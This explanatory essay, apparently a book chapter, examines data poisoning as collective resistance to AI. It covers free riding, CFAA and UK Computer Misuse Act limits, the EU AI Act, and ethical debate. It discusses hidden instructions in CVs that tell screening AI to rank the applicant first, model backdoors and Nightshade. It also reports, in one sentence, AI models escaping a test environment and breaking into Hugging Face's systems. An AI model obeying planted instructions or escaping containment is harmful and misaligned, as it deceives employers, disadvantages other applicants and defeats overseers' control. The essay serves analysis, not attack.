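People who would benefit from a collective's success may prefer to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues adapt an economic model of this problem, known as free riding. Taking part costs *c*, a member's benefit is S(α), and people who stay out get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining pays when

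S(α) > *c*/(1 − γ)

If *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join once success passes 40%. With a perfect model, Δ equal to 1 and a signal found in 0.05% of other records, about 830 people in a million are enough to guarantee 40% success. Below that level, each member may lose by taking part, so a union or fan club might have to compensate early members. Above it, the collective can grow without help. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, people never have a reason to join, because success would have to pass 200%.

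The goal largely determines how much outsiders gain. If a model learns to ignore video length, everyone who makes videos benefits, whether or not they helped. A secret symbol on a CV helps only those who know about it, which gives people a stronger reason to join. Fans are an exception, since they may enjoy promoting a band even if it would succeed just as well without them.

Keeping a signal secret makes recruiting harder. Organisers have to tell every new member what to do, and any member could reveal the signal to the operator or deliberately spoil it. Karan and colleagues cite research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that smaller and more homogeneous groups manage shared resources better. An existing organisation whose members trust one another, such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association, may therefore have an advantage over a larger group of strangers who answer a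 public appeal.

Rarity also makes a signal easier to detect. If 100 CVs share the same label and a symbol that no other CV contains, an operator that looks for such patterns can find them quickly. It can then delete the symbol from every CV before training, with almost no effect on honest applicants. Playlists are harder to clean up, because the song is real and the fans may well like it. An operator could ignore any song that thousands of people add in the same week, but it would then miss most new hits.

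## Legal limits and harm to other people

A fan who adds a song to their own playlist is using a streaming service in the ordinary way. Someone who breaks into the service and adds the song to strangers' playlists is committing a crime, even if the recommender learns the same thing from both. The law depends less on what a model learns than on how the data got there. Before acting, a person can get a rough idea of the risk by asking five questions:

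1. Whose data does the act change?
2. Whose computer system does it enter?
3. What has the person agreed to, in a contract or in terms of service?
4. Who else relies on the output?
5. Can anyone reverse the act?

An operator can ask the same questions when deciding whether to filter the data, talk to the person or call the police.

| Act | Data changed | System entered | Agreement | Who else relies on the output | Reversible? |
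|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one's own picture | One's own | One's own site, or a platform | The platform's terms, usually none with the scraper | Users of a model trained on it | New uploads only |
| Posting false text on other people's sites | The site owner's pages | The site | The site's terms | Readers, and users of the model | The owner can delete the post but not the copies |
| Mislabelling paid work | The operator's dataset | The labelling platform | A contract to label honestly | Users of the model | Before training, if records show who labelled what |
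| Sabotaging an employer's model | The employer's | The employer's | An employment contract | Every customer | If a clean copy exists |
| Hiding instructions in an application | One's own CV | The employer's screening program | Often a declaration that the application is true | The employer and the other applicants | Until somebody gets the job |

### Computer misuse and contract

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One part prohibits getting information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a police database to sell what he found. The Supreme Court held that this didn't break the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database and had only misused it. Another part prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending it "a program, information,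 code, or command". Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. One appeals court applied this to a union that had flooded a company with emails and calls.

The equivalent UK offence is broader. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers any act in relation to a computer that the person knows is unauthorised, if they intend to make a program work worse or data less reliable, or are reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment counts, and the person needn't have a particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that someone who runs an email system implicitly consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt it. A court could reason similarly about a comment form or a labelling tool.

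An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with computer systems and data, but each country writes its own offences. In *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, Schoettner (2026) points to two German offences, data alteration and computer sabotage. Computer sabotage can include entering data in order to harm someone, if it seriously disrupts data processing that matters to them.

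No court in these places appears to have ruled on whether poisoning a model through scraped data is a computer crime. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) calls the legal status of poisoning by individuals "less clear" and says such poisoning would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes terms of use as AI companies' main hope for private enforcement, because intellectual property law is a poor fit. But terms bind only people who accept them. They could apply to someone who rates chatbot answers dishonestly, but are unlikely to apply to an artist whose site a crawler visits. Companies sometimes describe a breach of their terms as hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. After *Van Buren*, breaking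 the terms of a service one is allowed to use is usually not enough for a CFAA offence.

### The five acts

Altering one's own picture carries the least legal risk, because the artist changes their own file and the company then chooses to scrape it. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, considers the argument that someone who poisons data uses the trainer as a tool to reach the model, but calls this a novel theory that a court might not accept. Nightshade is somewhat riskier than Glaze because it is designed to make models malfunction. UK law also prohibits supplying a program while believing that people are likely to use it for computer misuse, so a ruling against Nightshade's users could affect its developers too.

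If the artist instead licenses the pictures to a company for training, secretly supplying poisoned files could breach the contract, and taking payment for them could be fraud. Data protection law rarely restricts what people do with their own portraits, but a group photograph also contains other people's personal data.

Posting false text on someone else's site is riskier, though a charge of unauthorised access is unlikely in the US if the comment form is open to everyone. Guessing a password to edit a page is illegal in all three jurisdictions, and posting enough to slow the site down could count as damage. US courts may hesitate to treat ordinary English as an attack on a computer. In 2008 Boston's transit authority used the CFAA to try to stop students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway free. The judge refused to keep a temporary ban in place, because a talk to an audience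 was probably not the kind of "transmission" the law meant. The case settled without a final ruling.

Other laws apply regardless of what a model learns from the text. A false claim about a person may be defamatory, and under EU and UK data protection law that person can ask the site or the model's operator to correct or erase it. An employee of a car company who poses as a satisfied customer can break consumer protection rules in the US, the EU and the UK.

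Someone might also have an AI agent do the posting. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without direct human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) leaves open whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for what an autonomous agent does. A person who told an agent to plant false text would have a much weaker excuse.

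Crowdworkers have permission to enter labels, so under *Van Buren* wrong labels probably don't exceed their access. Deliberate mislabelling still breaks the contract, and claiming payment for it could be fraud. US courts have not tested whether it also counts as "damage" to the dataset, and a UK prosecutor could argue that the operator had consented only to honest labels. A tired mistake or a sincere minority view is not an offence, because the worker neither lies nor knowingly does anything unauthorised. A low agreement score is therefore not enough evidence to accuse a worker. An operator that records labellers' race or politics to study their disagreements is also handling data that EU and UK law specially protects.

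Sabotaging an employer's model is the clearest crime of the five. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT administrator who had damaged his employer's systems argued that his job authorised him to delete files. An appeals court upheld his conviction because his permission to maintain the systems did not allow him to harm them. In the UK, the maximum sentence rises to 14 years for an act that risks serious damage, such as disruption to health services, and to life imprisonment if it risks serious injury or death. If the sabotage alters personal data, EU and UK law may also require the employer to notify the regulator within 72 hours. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report wrongdoing, but don't protect sabotage.

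When a job application contains hidden text, what the text says matters more than the hiding itself. A hidden list of real skills is not a lie about qualifications, but a list of invented skills is, and the UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine as well as to a person. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored a confiscation order of about £97,000 against a man who had lied about his qualifications to get senior jobs. US prosecutors could use the wire fraud law, which covers electronic schemes to get money by false statements. Hidden text that tells the AI to rank the applicant first is harder to classify, because it states no fact.

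Kilovaty argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that using prompt injection to get round a model's coded restrictions is unauthorised access under the CFAA. He compares it to slipping commands into a database query, but acknowledges that a court may regard the restrictions as a "speed bump" instead of a real barrier. His theory is also a poor fit for job applicants who hide text in their applications, since the offence requires obtaining information and they want an interview. Albert and colleagues think "damage" is more likely where an effect lasts or reaches other users, and one skewed ranking may do neither. The UK offence fits better, because hidden text arguably makes the ranking less reliable, but no court appears to have tested this.

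In practice, an applicant is more likely to be rejected, or dismissed if the employer finds out later. EU law offers a safer way to challenge a screening program. An applicant can usually ask for a person to review an important decision if it was entirely automated, and the UK has a similar right.

### The duty to resist poisoning

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against data poisoning. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it. According to National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit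 and law enforcement. Other high-risk rules, including those for AI built into products such as medical devices, will wait until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The duty falls on providers and creates no new offence for the public. A company that sells CV-screening software will have to guard against hidden text, but the Act doesn't punish an applicant who hides it. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider that discards every unusual label as possible poisoning could make its system secure but leave it working badly for the minority whose labels it discarded.

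### Four criteria for resistance

Legality doesn't settle whether an act is right, since people may have good reasons to break an unjust law and some lawful acts harm others. In their 2023 paper, Agnew and colleagues judge ways of resisting AI by four criteria:

- **Consent:** The best tools need only the consent of the people harmed. Audits and ethics guidelines do worse because the model's owner has to act on them.
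- **Accessibility:** People should already have the knowledge and resources to use the tool.
- **Speed:** It should work in time to stop the harm.
- **Safety:** Its costs and risks should be small compared with the harm.

"Consent" here refers to whose cooperation a tool needs to work. A company that profits from a harmful system can ignore an audit, but it can't stop an artist from altering a picture. The criterion doesn't cover whether other people affected would agree. The discussion of safety doesn't cover this either, and mostly concerns risks to the resister, such as losing a job, being banned from a platform or facing state violence. Agnew and colleagues recall that Britain made loom-smashing a capital crime and executed 60 to 70 Luddites.

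Glaze does well on all four criteria. Artists can use it for free, without anyone's permission, and can apply it to a new picture before anyone can copy it. The main drawback is that it slightly distorts the picture. Artists who don't know that mimics can remove the cloak may also post more than they otherwise would.

Hidden instructions in a CV do almost as well on the four criteria. They do not require the employer's cooperation, anyone with a word processor can add them, and they work on the next ranking. They are less safe, because an employer with a detector may reject the applicant. But an applicant who moves up the ranking this way displaces others who are subject to the same screening program. The four criteria measure only how useful an act is to the person who does it, so who else relies on the output has to be considered separately.

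### The dispute over dual use

Agnew and colleagues accept that people could use these tools against beneficial systems, for example to hide from face recognition while committing a crime. They call such uses "a feature, not a bug". They argue that if everybody can resist AI, a small elite can't decide alone how to use it, and anyone who builds a system that affects many people will need mass consent. They doubt that the tools help the powerful much, since governments and large companies already have stronger means of coercion. They also point out that poisoning is easiest for the people they want to empower, because those people produce the data.

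Others defend resistance on similar grounds. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024) quotes Brunton and Nissenbaum's view that muddying one's data "disproportionately aids the weak against the strong". *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) argues that governments have such an advantage in surveillance that even small improvements in citizens' defences matter, though it lists an arms race and platform bans among the risks. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) notes that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only future datasets, which leaves artists with few other ways to protect themselves.

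These arguments are strongest for people who alter their own pictures and much weaker for text on the web, where anyone can produce data and whoever has the most money can produce the most. Chinese state media and the Pravda network already publish far more than any group of volunteers could. A fraudster promoting a fake investment can use the same methods as a clinic that wants chatbots to give its correct opening hours.

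The appeal to mass consent is also weak if a few people can spoil a system that millions want to use, as the 250-document backdoor suggests, because each of them can then veto the system without asking the millions. The operator may have caused the grievance, but poisoning a medical model can harm a patient who relies on it and has no way to know that anything is wrong. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* raises a milder concern about Nightshade, that the public will have to cope with unreliable models if companies fail to repair poisoned datasets.

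The harm to others varies widely, and researchers can sometimes measure it. When fans promoted a song through their playlists, other artists lost little. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also considers an optimistic case in which listeners would have liked the promoted song anyway. In that case, the fans' campaign made the recommender more accurate. A backdoor or an invented qualification is unlikely to have such a benefit.

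In their 2024 paper on protecting text, Agnew and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They argue for resistance where there is a clear imbalance of power and people intend to protect themselves from harm. They acknowledge that people with "reprehensible views" can use the same tactics. Their criteria exclude state propagandists and most fraudsters in principle, but a tool can't be limited to users with the right motives.

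Stuff suggests that poisoning could be a form of civil disobedience if AI companies seriously violate people's rights with the state's approval. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience could help to stabilise a constitutional democracy. But Rawls had in mind public acts by people willing to accept the legal consequences, which excludes a labeller who secretly corrupts a dataset. An artist who announces that their portfolio contains poisoned pictures comes fairly close to what Rawls described, and also gives operators a chance to leave the pictures alone.

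Open pressure can also work, although it does badly on the first criterion because it needs the consent of people in power. DeVrio and colleagues cite the protests over A-level exam grades that an algorithm had generated. The authorities replaced those grades with teachers' assessments, which changed the results for students whether or not they had protested.
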